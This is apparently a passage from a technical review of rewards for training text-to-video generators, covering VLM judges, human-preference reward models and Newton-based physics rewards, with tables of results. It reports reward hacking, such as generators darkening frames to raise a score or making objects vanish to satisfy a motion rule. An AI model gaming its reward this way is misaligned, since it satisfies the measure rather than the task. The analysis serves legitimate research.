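Δ(x) = ‖ε − ε_ref‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ‖²

For an accepted clip x⁺ and a rejected clip x⁻, the loss is −log σ(β·[Δ(x⁺) − Δ(x⁻)]), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss also falls when the network gets worse at denoising the rejected clip, so DPO pushes the generator away from failures, which RWR with a yes-or-no reward can't do.

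### What people accepted

Human raters, given the same instructions as Gemini, accepted 19.4% of the untrained generator's clips and 21.1% after supervised fine-tuning on its own clips with no reward. On the test prompts alone, they accepted 18.1% and 13.4%, respectively. The table gives human acceptance after training on each reward.

| Reward | RWR, all prompts | RWR, test prompts | DPO, all prompts | DPO, test prompts |
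|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.5% | 12.5% | 24.5% | 23.4% |
| HPSv2 | 24.9% | 21.6% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| PickScore | 22.2% | 11.6% | 25.1% | 22.5% |
| Optical flow | 24.1% | 10.0% | 26.2% | 24.1% |
| Gemini's verdict | 31.1% | 23.4% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

The evaluation averages over the top eight of 32 clips per prompt, so the scores probably overstate every model's performance, and the differences between models matter more. Over all 160 prompts, DPO on Gemini's judgments beat the next-best reward by 7.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 if the clips are independent. Clips from the same prompt resemble each other, so the true standard error is larger, but the lead is probably real.

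The case for the VLM is weaker on the test prompts. DPO on its verdict raised acceptance by 10 points, but DPO on any of the other rewards raised it by 4 to 7 points, even though three of them can't detect events. The VLM's lead over HPSv2 was 3.1 points, less than its standard error of about 3.5. Much of the improvement on those prompts therefore seems to come from DPO itself, or from something all five rewards share, such as higher scores for less garbled pictures.

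RWR shows the opposite pattern. With CLIP, PickScore or optical flow as the reward, it made the generator worse on the test prompts than before training, as did supervised fine-tuning. Furuta and colleagues suspect that both methods generalise badly because they never make bad clips less likely. They also say that RWR overfits when trained on Gemini's feedback, since Gemini's acceptance rate on the test prompts fell from 51.6% to 50.9%. Human raters, however, accepted more clips after this training than before.

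Standard quality measures barely reflected the improvement. On VBench, a widely used benchmark, DPO on the VLM's verdict raised motion smoothness from 0.9265 to 0.9279, while human acceptance rose by almost 15 points.

In Gemini's evaluations, the gains were largest for scenes with several objects and for falling objects. Furuta and colleagues think a VLM can judge these more easily. Multi-step actions remained hard. For "stuffing a bottle opener into a drawer", the trained generator got no further than the first step, perhaps because its clips included too few complete sequences to reinforce.

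### A judge that accepts too much

Before training, Gemini accepted 52.7% of the clips and people accepted 19.4%, so people rejected at least 63% of the clips that Gemini accepted. VideoAgent's judge was also too lenient under its original prompt.

It's surprising that such a lenient judge helped at all. It's even more surprising that DPO raised human acceptance by 14.7 points but Gemini's own acceptance rate by only 3.5, because training on a flawed measure usually raises the measure more than what people care about.

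A simple model accounts for the gap. Suppose Gemini accepts a share a of the good clips, meaning those that people accept, and a share b of the bad ones. If q is the share of good clips, Gemini accepts b + (a − b)·q of all clips. Since q rose by 14.7 points and Gemini's rate rose by 3.5 points, a − b must be about 0.24. With q starting at 19.4%, Gemini would accept about 72% of good clips (a) and 48% of bad ones (b). (The RWR figures give 78% and 47%.) This assumes that training didn't change how Gemini judges a clip of a given quality, which nobody checked.

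If those rates also held for the clips used in DPO training, about 26% of accepted clips and 11% of rejected ones would be good. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected clip, both would be bad 65% of the time, only the accepted clip would be good 23% of the time, and only the rejected clip would be good 8% of the time. Most comparisons would then teach the generator nothing about correct motion. But the informative ones would be right almost three times as often as wrong, and with thousands of clips that is enough to improve the generator's motion.

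Furuta and colleagues also tested the judge by comparing real videos with generated ones, assuming that the real video is always better. When Gemini received both clips together, it preferred the real one 62.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When it scored each clip separately, the real one scored higher 90.3% of the time. They therefore used separate scoring, and took the 90.3% as evidence that VLMs can replace human supervision.

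That figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because a judge that accepts 52.7% of generated clips can accept the real clip and reject the generated one in at most 47.3% of pairs. Either this test used much worse clips or a finer score, or it counted ties as correct. It's also easier than the test needed in training, where both clips are generated and the judge has to pick the one in which the bottle really leaves the shelf.

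### Good at ranking models, poor at ranking prompts

To compare Gemini with people more directly, Furuta and colleagues averaged the verdicts of each for 12 models: the untrained one, one with plain fine-tuning and ten trained on a reward. Gemini's acceptance rate correlated with the human rate at 0.746 across those models, but at only 0.231 across prompts.

Both can be true, because the two comparisons average away different errors. Suppose Gemini accepts nearly any clip of someone folding a cloth but few clips of a pen falling off a table, while people are equally strict about both. Gemini will then rank the two prompts incorrectly. But every model was tested on the same prompts, so this leniency about cloth raises each model's average by the same amount and doesn't affect the differences between models. Each model's average also covers about 1,280 clips, so random mistakes on single clips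 largely cancel.

The correlation of 0.746 somewhat overstates how well Gemini agrees with people. Two of the 12 models had been trained on Gemini's verdict, and both Gemini and people rank those two highest. For the other ten, the published acceptance rates give a correlation of about 0.38, which could easily be chance. Training on Gemini's verdict did work, but there is otherwise little evidence that Gemini can pick the better of two training recipes.

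The weak correlation across prompts affects RWR more than DPO. RWR pools the accepted clips from all prompts, so the generator trains most on the prompts whose clips the judge overrates. DPO compares clips for the same prompt, so overrating every clip of folded cloth does no harm as long as the judge ranks the better one first. GRPO avoids the same problem by subtracting the group's average. Comparing clips within a prompt may partly explain why DPO did better on the test prompts. DPO depends most on whether Gemini and people agree about two clips of one prompt, which neither correlation measures.

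### Training for longer

After the first round, Furuta and colleagues generated new clips with the improved models, collected new verdicts and trained again. The share of clips Gemini accepted rose from 52.7% to 56.4% and then 58.8% with RWR. With DPO it rose from 52.7% to 56.2% and then barely changed, reaching 56.3%. Their explanation is that after one round the two clips in a pair are about equally good, so a yes-or-no judge can no longer reliably tell them apart.

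Only Gemini scored the second round. RWR's extra 2.4 points are little more than one standard error, and the generator could have learned to make videos that Gemini scores higher without making objects move more correctly. Human ratings would have settled this, and they were especially needed because human and Gemini ratings of RWR had already disagreed on the test prompts.

As DPO training to raise the HPSv2 score continued, the score kept rising, but Gemini accepted fewer of the clips and the frames darkened. A darker picture can apparently score higher even though the event in the prompt no longer happens. Stopping the same training earlier gave one of the better results in the table, but the HPSv2 score alone would not have shown when to stop.

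### Questions about impossible events

*VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested successors to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 18 other VLMs on videos made to contain impossible events. Experts wrote 141 prompts likely to provoke mistakes, gave them to seven video generators, and wrote 3,233 questions about the resulting 987 clips. In one clip, someone shoots a watermelon, which explodes and then becomes whole again. In another, a quail turns into a rooster.

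The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered 51.4% of the test questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.8% and GPT-4o 45.5%. The questions were open-ended, so a score near 50% doesn't mean a model was guessing. The experts deliberately looked for points on which models and people differ, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on an average clip. They also date from spring 2025, and newer models may do much better.

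The type of mistake is more informative than the rate. Models often answered from what usually happens instead of what the clip showed. They missed that a shot watermelon had reassembled itself, because shot watermelons normally break. One model, given a clip of a falling feather and rock, described a classic demonstration of Galileo's principle that didn't match the footage. This is an especially serious fault in a reward, because the judge fills in correct physics where the generator got it wrong. The same problem is why the VLM in the previous section's robot judge described the frames without seeing the instruction.

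More reasoning didn't help. Video-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with reinforcement learning to reason about real videos, scored 50.8% when it answered directly and 48.3% when it reasoned step by step first. The model it started from scored 51.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning makes the model more likely to conclude that the normal outcome occurred.

They then used GRPO to train the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instead of the generator. The reward was the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one, as measured by a small language model. Training on 3,000 questions about ordinary real videos raised the score from 51.0% to 51.5%. Training on 800 questions about synthetic clips raised it to 53.4%, and training on 1,000 questions about real-world physics followed by those 800 raised it to 54.2%. That is about 78 more correct answers out of 2,433 than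 before training. Examples of impossible video seem to help more per question than examples of real video, but after training on 800 of them, the judge still got nearly half the questions wrong.

### Judges that name and time the fault

*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that shows which object went wrong and when, which a single verdict doesn't. Before any frame is available, a language model turns the prompt into separate claims, each with a plan for checking it. Other programs then track and count objects, read signs, analyze the soundtrack and subtract the camera's movement. The judge marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown, and one contradiction fails the clip.

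One prompt required a dolphin to go down and disappear. The tracker showed the dolphin rising by about twice its own radius and staying visible in all 121 frames, contradicting both parts of the claim. If a claim is about the order of two events, the system confirms that both happened before comparing their times, because a program that searches for an event will often return its best guess even when the event never happened.

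Xu and colleagues tested the system on 149 clips in which a person had noted 304 flaws. It found 228 of them, or 75%. A method that breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions for the same VLM found 164. But that VLM found 222 when it was shown the whole clip and asked to list the flaws, which took one call per clip. Of the system's 228 finds, 83 came from a stronger closed model that rejected claims the VLM had accepted. The system's main advantage is that it keeps the evidence for each decision, so a person can check it.

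Only 26% of the system's 871 findings matched a flaw that the annotator had noted. Some of the others may be real flaws that the single annotator missed, but a generator trained on the findings would be learning to avoid many supposed flaws that no human had noted. All the clips contained flaws, so the test doesn't measure how often the system reports a flaw in a clean clip. Xu and colleagues also developed the system on the same clips.

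There is even less evidence on object motion. Most of the flaws were problems such as missing actions, wrong counts and garbled text. Only seven concerned physical motion, and the system found four of those. The measuring tools abstained on 166 of the 227 checks that used them, most often because they couldn't find the object.

An easy way to improve such a judge is to give it written advice. Xu and colleagues had the judge draw lessons from flaws it had missed, such as to check a required number of objects separately at the beginning, middle and end of a clip. With lessons from 25 clips, it found 375 of 502 other flaws, up from 340. Adding lessons from another 92 clips brought no further improvement. With the full set, the judge found 9 of 15 physical-motion flaws, the same number as with no lessons.

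Graded scores are the main alternative to a list of faults. VideoScore2, a VLM trained to rate generated clips, gives marks from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues compared it with their own system, VeriPhy, on how well 200 clips matched their prompts. VideoScore2 gave the same mark as people 33% of the time and was within one point 83% of the time, slightly better than VeriPhy's 31% and 76%. But being within one point is easy on a five-point scale, and VideoScore2 was worse at ranking the clips. Its correlation with human marks was 0.35, against 0.46 for VeriPhy, and on the 55 hardest clips it was 0.24 against 0.48. Correlation is the more relevant measure because training depends mostly on the ranking. The comparison left out physical plausibility, which VeriPhy doesn't grade on that scale.

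Nobody has yet trained a generator on VeriPhy's findings. Xu and colleagues instead added the findings to the prompt and generated the clips again with Cosmos3-Nano. Of the 87 clips that VeriPhy had flagged, 63 then scored higher by its own measure. Across all 589 clips, an independent automatic rater's average score for physical common sense was essentially unchanged, at 3.59 before and 3.58 after. That doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because 85% of the clips had nothing flagged. A rise of ten percentage points in the independent rater's pass rate among flagged clips would have raised the overall pass rate by only 1.5 points.

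## Human preferences as the reward for text-to-video models

Without special training for the task, Gemini accepted far more clips than people did. An alternative is to collect human comparisons of generated clips and train a VLM to predict them. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues did this with 182,000 comparisons. Many of these researchers work on the team behind Kling, the Chinese company Kuaishou's video generator. The two lead authors later wrote *Flow-GRPO*.

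### Three questions about each pair of clips

The researchers collected 16,000 prompts and used twelve text-to-video models to produce 108,000 clips, each three to six seconds long. They paired clips that different models had made from the same prompt. Three trained annotators judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

The annotators compared the two clips separately on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, and could call a tie on each. A single overall verdict would have combined these judgments, so a model trained on such verdicts could learn to let good visuals make up for wrong content. For example, it could learn to prefer a beautifully lit clip with one road worker to a dull clip that correctly shows two.

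Text alignment bears most directly on hallucination because it covers contradictions of the prompt, such as the wrong number of subjects, the wrong action or the wrong setting. The guidelines for motion quality penalize jumps between frames and movement that breaks physical laws, but they also reward graceful, clear and plentiful movement, so a clip can win on motion just by moving more. Li and colleagues warn in their post-training survey that stability and expressiveness can conflict, and the motion rating combines the two. Visual quality mostly covers appearance, such as sharpness, detail and composition, though one of its criteria addresses abnormal bodies and illogical scenes.

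### From comparisons to a score

The reward model, VideoReward, adapts a two-billion-parameter VLM to give each clip three scores. The usual way to learn a score from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores r_A and r_B of two clips into a probability:

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. If video A scores one point higher than video B, annotators should choose A 73% of the time.

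This formula leaves no room for ties, which are common. In the researchers' test set, raters called the motion a tie in about 59% of pairs, judging by the accuracy of a scorer that guesses at random and may call everything a tie. A model trained with the plain formula gave many tied pairs clearly different scores. Liu and colleagues therefore added a constant θ, which they set to 5:

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ·e^(r_B))

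The formula for B is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With a one-point lead, A now wins with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 5), or about 35%. B wins about 7% of the time, and they tie the other 58%. A needs a lead of about three points to win 80% of the time.

If a ball floats in both clips and the annotators call the motion a tie, training moves the two motion scores closer together rather than lowering both, because a comparison doesn't show how good either clip is in absolute terms. The annotators had also rated each clip from 1 to 5, which does show absolute quality. But a model trained on those ratings picked the clip with better motion in 65.6% of untied pairs, compared with 73.5% for a model trained on comparisons.

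VideoReward scores visual quality and motion before it processes the prompt, so the prompt can't affect those scores. It scores text alignment afterwards. On 26,457 new video pairs, excluding ties, it agreed with people 75.7% of the time on visual quality, 74.7% on motion and 72.2% on text alignment.

### Two training methods and one for generation

Liu and colleagues tested the reward on an internal flow model with one billion parameters. They relabelled the training pairs with VideoReward, so human judgement influenced the generator only through the reward model.

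Flow-RWR is reward-weighted regression with the weight e^r. Flow-DPO uses the same form of loss as Furuta and colleagues' DPO, except that the network predicts velocity instead of noise. Deriving it directly from the diffusion version replaces β with β(1 − t)², where t runs from 0 for a clean clip to 1 for pure noise. The penalty for moving away from the starting model then shrinks toward zero as the noise increases. Liu and colleagues found that this led to reward hacking, so they kept β constant.

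Their third method, reward guidance, leaves the generator's weights alone. While a clip is taking shape, the method shifts the predicted velocity v at every step after the start:

ṽ = v − w · t/(1 − t) · ∇r(x_t)

Here ∇r is the reward gradient and w sets the guidance strength. The reward model has to score half-finished, noisy clips, so the researchers trained a small one on noisy versions of the pairs. When they trained it on clean clips instead, guidance for motion did worse than no guidance, with a win rate of 38.6%.

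The table gives win rates on one set of prompts. A win means that VideoReward scored the new clip above the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred clips only | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Flow-RWR | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% |
| Flow-DPO, β varying with noise | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |
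| Guidance by text alignment only | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| Guidance by visual and motion quality equally | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

When β varied, the generator beat its pre-training version on visual and motion quality but matched the prompt less often. A weak penalty in the early steps, which set a clip's overall structure, may let the content drift away from the prompt. Guiding generation by visual and motion quality also made clips match the prompt less often. Weighting text alignment at 80% and visual and motion quality at 10% each raised all three win rates to between 60% and 67%.

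VideoReward both supplied the training labels and scored the results, so these win rates favour the qualities it rewards. On VBench, which doesn't use VideoReward, Flow-DPO with a constant β raised the total score only from 83.2 to 83.4, and the other training methods lowered it. Human raters who compared this version with the original broadly confirmed the gains, according to Liu and colleagues. They also report that training for too long badly damaged the videos, and that updating all the generator's weights could make it collapse, so they trained only small add-on matrices.

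### Are the gains more than looks?

Flow-DPO can improve text alignment without improving visual quality. Liu and colleagues also ran it with text alignment as the only reward, and its win rate was 65.5% on the prompts in the table and 84.5% on a set of difficult ones, such as a fox and a rabbit playing a piano duet. VBench's quality score barely changed, from 84.4 to 84.3, while its score for matching the prompt rose from 78.5 to 79.8. The difficult set seems to contain only about 71 prompts, so the 84.5% figure is imprecise, but the improvement is consistent with the other results.

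The motion results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report no training run with motion as the only reward, and plain fine-tuning on preferred clips reached 76.1% on motion, against 81.0% for Flow-DPO. On the difficult prompts, fine-tuning did slightly better than Flow-DPO, at 76.1% against 71.4%. Most of Flow-DPO's added improvement was therefore in looks and text alignment. When they guided generation by the motion score alone, the motion win rate reached 74.6%, but they give no visual score for that test. A higher motion score may also reflect smoother or livelier movement rather than fewer vanishing objects.

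The training clips came from twelve other generators, including several commercial products. Part of the improvement on every measure may therefore come from imitating better models, which could give the generator new abilities.

### Physical plausibility from 500 labels

Asking annotators a narrower question makes it easier to separate physics from looks. In *PhysMaster*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare clips by physical plausibility. The clips in each pair shared a generator, prompt and first frame and differed only in their initial random noise, so they were less likely to differ in style or sharpness.

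Ji and colleagues took a generator that animates a still image and added a network called PhysEncoder, which summarises the image for the generator. They trained the two networks together by supervised fine-tuning on examples of 17 kinds of physical events. They then applied DPO to the generator and afterwards to PhysEncoder, using only 500 human-labelled examples. After training, the summaries were similar for objects under the same forces, such as everything in mid-air.

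On 344 benchmark prompts, the score for physical common sense rose from 0.29 to 0.33 with fine-tuning and to 0.40 with DPO. The score for matching the prompt rose from 0.59 to 0.61 and then to 0.67. If the physics score is the share of clips that pass, the total gain is about three standard errors, and the part due to DPO is just under two. Without PhysEncoder, DPO raised the physics score only from 0.33 to 0.35, so most of the benefit of the labels seems to have depended on that extra network. When people chose the most physically faithful of three versions, they picked the final one 66.9% of the time for rigid objects and 71.1% for fluids.

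DPO added less in simulated scenes of falling objects, where the true motion was known and a program could label the pairs. Fine-tuning reduced the average position error from 0.107 to 0.053, and DPO reduced it further to 0.047.

### Keeping several people's faces apart

Some generators take photographs of several people and a prompt, and produce a video of them all. A common hallucination is swapping the people's facial features. A face-recognition program can score how similar the faces are to the photographs, but the score also depends on things other than identity, and a generator can raise it by pasting a photograph into the video. *Identity-GRPO* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a reward model on human comparisons.

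Three annotators judged each of 5,000 pairs, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers added 10,000 pairs with automatic labels. In some, they paired a real video with a generated one and assumed that the real one was better. The others were labeled by a vote among VLMs. On 500 test samples, the reward model agreed with people 85.3% of the time when trained on the human labels alone. Adding all the automatic labels lowered this to 81.2%. The researchers then kept only the 48% of automatic labels that agreed with the model trained on human labels, and gradually shifted training from those labels to the human ones. Accuracy rose to 89.0%, compared with 77.2% for the face-recognition program and 68.5% for the best general-purpose VLM.

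Meng and colleagues used the reward to train two generators, VACE and Phantom, with GRPO. In a test with 100 cases, people preferred the trained version of VACE 76% of the time and the trained version of Phantom 63% of the time. The clips in each group had to start from different noise because the reference photographs otherwise made them too similar. The reward for VACE reached 3.10 with different starting noise and 2.72 with the same noise. DanceGRPO found the opposite for ordinary video generation.

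Annotators were asked to judge identity, but the guidelines also told them to consider visual quality and the match with the prompt. The researchers removed pairs that differed greatly in prompt match, but describe no similar filter for visual quality. Some of the 76% may therefore reflect a preference for better-looking faces, regardless of whether the identity was correct.

### Preference training in released models

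Companies use human preferences in similar ways, but publish less evidence. In *Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on its video generator, annotators pick the best and worst clips on one aspect, provided that the best clip isn't inferior on any other. A clip that moves better but looks worse therefore can't be picked as best. But the winner may still both move and look better, so a model trained on these labels could learn to judge motion by looks.

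ByteDance trained three reward models: one for text alignment and structural stability, one for motion, and one for the appearance of selected frames. The generator learns directly from their reward gradients. ByteDance claims this worked better than DPO, GRPO and the older reinforcement-learning method PPO, but gives no figures for the comparison. Its published reward curves rise steadily, but they show only that the generator learned to produce videos that score higher on these reward models.

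The report also describes a source of hallucination outside the generator. Seedance uses a language model to expand a user's short prompt into a detailed description, and that model sometimes changed the prompt's meaning. A video can then follow the expanded prompt and still show something the user didn't ask for. ByteDance used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites to reduce these errors.

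On 10 June 2025, Seedance 1.0 led a public leaderboard on which people choose between clips. Its 61-point lead over Google's Veo 3 Preview in text-to-video corresponds to winning about 59% of direct comparisons. The leaderboard measures overall appeal, and the result also depends on ByteDance's data and architecture. A later report, *RewardDance* (2025), gives human ratings of text alignment for a version of Seedance 1.0 trained with a newer reward model. The developers report an average of 1.66, against 1.63 for Veo 3.0 and 1.57 for Kling 2.1. The lead over Veo is too small to mean much without error margins.

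In 2026, developers combined human preferences with more kinds of feedback. *TeleBoost* (2026) first applies GRPO to goals that a reward model can score, such as consistency over time, and then DPO to overall human preferences, which its developers think a single score can't capture. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a report on models that generate video with sound, lists eight rewards. Two score the picture. HPSv3, a successor to the image-preference score HPSv2, has a weight of 1.5, and what appears to be VideoAlign, another name for Liu and colleagues' reward model, has a weight of 1.0. Three rewards for matching sound to picture also count towards the video's training signal, with a combined weight of 2.75. Most of that signal therefore comes from still-image preferences and synchronization, which wouldn't necessarily penalize an object that vanishes silently.

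### What human labels cost and miss

None of these developers gives a price per label, but the amount of work can be estimated. Three annotators answering three questions about each of 182,000 pairs produce about 1.6 million answers. If each annotator spent one minute on a pair, the job would take 9,100 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Ji and colleagues needed far fewer labels but still call the work costly and slow.

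*Reg-DPO* (2025) avoids labelling by pairing each real video with a generated one and always preferring the real one. Its developers point out that the two clips differ widely and that the pairs are free of annotator bias. But such pairs don't show which of two generated clips has the more believable fall. Meng and colleagues' result also suggests that automatic labels can make a judge worse unless someone filters them.

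Human raters also disagree with each other. Ji and colleagues mention this as a weakness of human feedback, and Liu and colleagues needed a reviewer for disputed pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report how often raters disagreed, so it's hard to know how much of VideoReward's 25% error on motion comes from the model and how much from pairs people would disagree on.

Labels become less useful as generators improve. VideoScore, an earlier reward model trained mainly on clips from older generators, agreed with people on 71.7% of untied pairs from such generators but only 50.2% of pairs from newer ones, which is no better than chance. A reward model trained on newer clips can also be a poor fit for older ones. When Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on older clips, they used only its text score, because the clips' looks and motion differed too much from its training data. The newest generator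 in VideoReward's training data dates from September 2024, two years before *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*. ByteDance addresses this problem by alternating between improving the generator and improving the reward models.

More labels won't help if people can't see the error. A ball dropped from two metres takes about 0.64 seconds to land. If gravity were 20% weaker, it would take 0.71 seconds, which is less than two frames longer at 24 frames per second. Few viewers would notice, especially without knowing the height of the drop. VideoReward is even less suited to detecting this error because it samples two frames per second. The falling ball appears in at most two of those frames, and measuring acceleration takes at least three positions.

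An inaccurate fall that nobody finds odd may not matter in entertainment. Films and advertisements are meant to convince their viewers, so viewers' judgement is the right target. The error does matter when a robot learns from the video. A robot that practised catching balls in this video would close its hand about 0.07 seconds too late.

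## Newton's laws as a reward for falling and sliding objects

Viewers may not notice that a ball falls 20% too slowly, but a program that tracks the ball can measure the error. Since physics determines how a dropped object moves, developers can score a generated fall without human ratings. In 2025, one group trained a video generator by comparing its falls with simulated ones, and another group trained one by checking whether the motion obeyed a rule derived from Newton's laws.

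### Comparing a fall with its simulation

Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, studied a single task in which the generator receives a picture of an object in mid-air and has to show it falling and hitting whatever is below. About 15 volunteers hung everyday objects from thin wires, released them and filmed the drops with phones on tripods to make 361 test clips. A tracking program follows the object in the real and the generated clip, and the position error is the average distance between the object's centres in matching frames.

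Eight existing generators did badly. In many of their clips the object never moved, and in some it rose. OpenAI's original Sora had a position error of 0.174, and the best of the eight, CogVideoX, had 0.138.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Open-Sora 1.2, an open model, on 5,000 simulated two-second clips of falling objects. This fine-tuning, which used no reward, cut the error on the real clips from 0.175 to 0.076. They then used reward gradients to bring each generated clip closer to the simulated clip that began with the same picture. They tried three rewards separately, based on similar optical flow, similar depth (the estimated distance of each pixel from the camera) and overlap between the outlines of the object. The flow and depth rewards each lowered the error to 0.067, and the outline reward lowered it to 0.075. Fine-tuning without a reward therefore produced more than 90% of the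 total improvement.

Li and colleagues measure object permanence, or whether an object continues to exist, by the overlap between its generated and true outlines. On simulated clips with unfamiliar objects, the flow reward lowered the position error from 0.028 to 0.022 but also cut this overlap from 0.129 to 0.071. Only the outline reward raised the overlap, to 0.145. Despite more accurate motion, the fully trained models still generated some clips in which an object disappears after a collision, one of the most basic hallucinations.

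The model was also less accurate outside its training range. In training, objects fell from heights between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. When Li and colleagues tested greater heights and distances, the average error in the time of impact rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. For comparison, a fall from one metre takes 0.45 seconds.

A single picture often doesn't determine how long an object should take to fall. A small box nearby and a large box farther away can look identical, but the distant one is higher up and takes longer to land. Li and colleagues trained a model on such ambiguous scenes and generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. The individual falls were consistent with a possible three-dimensional scene, but the spread of fall times was wrong for all 50 pictures. Comparing a generated clip with one simulated clip can't correct this, because it penalises a correct fall of the distant box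 when the simulation contained the near one.

### A rule that needs no reference

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, proposed a reward based on a law of motion. Their method, NewtonRewards, relies on the fact that a constant force produces a constant acceleration. If v is the object's velocity, a its acceleration and Δt the time between frames, then

v_{t+1} = v_t + a·Δt and v_t = v_{t−1} + a·Δt

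Subtracting one equation from the other removes the acceleration:

v_{t+1} − 2v_t + v_{t−1} = 0

A program can't measure velocity directly from a video, so Le and colleagues use optical flow, in pixels per frame, as a stand-in. The next frame's flow, minus twice the current frame's, plus the previous frame's, should be zero. Training penalises the square of the result.

Suppose the flow of a falling ball is 2, 4 and 6 pixels in three successive steps. The rule gives 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, so there is no penalty. If the ball lurches and the flows are 2, 4 and 9, the result is 9 − 8 + 2 = 3, and the penalty is 9. If nothing moves, the flows are 0, 0 and 0, and the result is again 0.

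The rule checks only that the acceleration is constant, not that it is correct. Flows of 1, 2 and 3 pass, although the ball accelerates at half the proper rate. Flows of −2, −4 and −6 pass, although the ball accelerates upwards. Flows of 4, 4 and 4 pass, although the ball falls at a steady speed, as if there were no gravity. The ball under 20% weaker gravity also passes, and viewers would miss that error too.

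Rewarding the correct acceleration would require more information, because a falling object accelerates on screen at f·g/Z, where g is gravity, f is the camera's focal length and Z is the object's distance from the camera. The same fall therefore looks half as fast from twice as far away. NewtonRewards doesn't need to know the distance, as long as it hardly changes during the motion. The generator also receives the first four frames of each clip, which already show the right acceleration. If it then switched to a different acceleration, it would break the rule at that moment, but continuing at the wrong rate afterwards would not be penalized.

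Landings are another difficulty. The free-fall clips last two seconds, but a drop of 0.5 to 1.5 metres takes only 0.32 to 0.55 seconds, so the object must land or leave the picture early in the clip. If it hits the floor and stops, the flows might be 6, 8 and 0, which give −10. The rule would then penalise a correct landing more than the lurch in the earlier example.

### Why the objects vanished

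When Le and colleagues trained the generator on this rule alone, objects slowed down or disappeared, and the average flow fell from 0.102 to 0.034. They identify this as reward hacking, since a video without motion trivially satisfies the rule.

In the worked examples, the motionless video only ties with the correct fall, which wouldn't by itself push the generator towards an empty scene. In practice, though, a correct fall probably never scores exactly zero, because landings break the rule and optical flow estimates contain errors. If a program applies the rule at every pixel, the edges of a moving object also break it. A pixel that the ball reaches and then leaves may have flows of 0, 4 and 0, which give −8. A motionless video incurs none of these penalties, so removing the ball is an easy way to improve the score.

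NewtonRewards therefore adds a term that compares the clip's appearance with a simulated video of the same scene. V-JEPA 2, a network trained to represent the content of videos, converts each frame into a list of numbers z. The penalty is the average squared difference between the generated and simulated frames:

(1/T) · Σ_t ‖z_t(generated) − z_t(simulated)‖²

Here T is the number of frames. If the ball disappears from the generated clip while it is still falling in the simulation, the two lists differ and the penalty rises. Le and colleagues call this mass conservation because, they argue, an object's appearance is related to its material and therefore to its mass. The method does not measure mass, so "appearance term" is more accurate. The term may also discourage wrong accelerations, because the simulated frames show where the object should be at each moment.

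With both terms, the average flow was 0.071, twice as much motion as with the rule alone but still 30% less than before. Without the average flow of the simulated videos for comparison, it's unclear whether the generator's objects moved too much before or too little afterwards.

The appearance term also brought the generated motion closer to the rule of constant acceleration. The sum of the horizontal and vertical deviations was 0.00165 before this training, 0.00132 after training on the rule alone and 0.00071 after training on both terms. Making objects vanish was therefore a poor solution even when measured only by the rule. Training probably led to it because it was easy to reach.

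### Better scores without the object

Le and colleagues built NewtonBench-60K, a set of simulated videos with 50,000 clips for training and 10,000 for testing. It covers five motions: free fall, a horizontal throw, an upward throw that follows a parabola, sliding down a ramp and sliding up one. A fixed camera views the scene from the side, so all movement in the picture comes from the object. They fine-tuned Open-Sora 1.2 on the training clips, then trained that model further with NewtonRewards or one of the PISA rewards.

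The table shows results on test clips within the training range. Lower errors and higher overlap are better. The last column averages the relative improvement on five measures: the three shown, the velocity error, and a second measure of how well the outlines match.

| Training after fine-tuning | Position error | Overlap | Acceleration error | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 3.32 | – |
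| PISA, optical flow | 0.104 | 0.118 | 2.72 | 7.2% |
| PISA, depth | 0.108 | 0.115 | 3.47 | 0.0% |
| PISA, outlines | 0.110 | 0.114 | 3.29 | 0.7% |
| Constant-acceleration rule alone | 0.106 | 0.117 | 2.53 | 8.1% |
| Appearance term alone | 0.111 | 0.115 | 3.33 | 0.3% |
| NewtonRewards, both terms | 0.096 | 0.127 | 3.04 | 9.75% |

NewtonRewards had the best average, with the position error down 12.4% and the acceleration error down 8.5%. It also improved on fine-tuning for each of the five motions, whereas the PISA flow reward made sliding down a ramp considerably worse. Its lead over that reward is modest, though. (Le and colleagues print 7.61% for the flow reward and 0.37% for the depth reward, but their own columns average to 7.2% and about zero.)

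An average of percentages can also make small changes look large. Overlap contributed the most to the average, rising by 14.8%, but this was only an increase from 0.110 to 0.127. After training, the generated and true outlines still shared about an eighth of their combined area.

The rule alone cut the acceleration error by 23.8%, far more than the full method, even though it made objects vanish. The way the error is calculated probably explains this. A program tracks the object's centre, calculates its acceleration from three successive positions and compares that with the simulation. At 16 frames per second, the calculation multiplies any wobble in the tracked position by at least 256. An object that moves less probably wobbles less too, so the error can fall even if the motion becomes less realistic. A vanished object has no centre to track, and if the program skips those frames, they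 don't add to the error.

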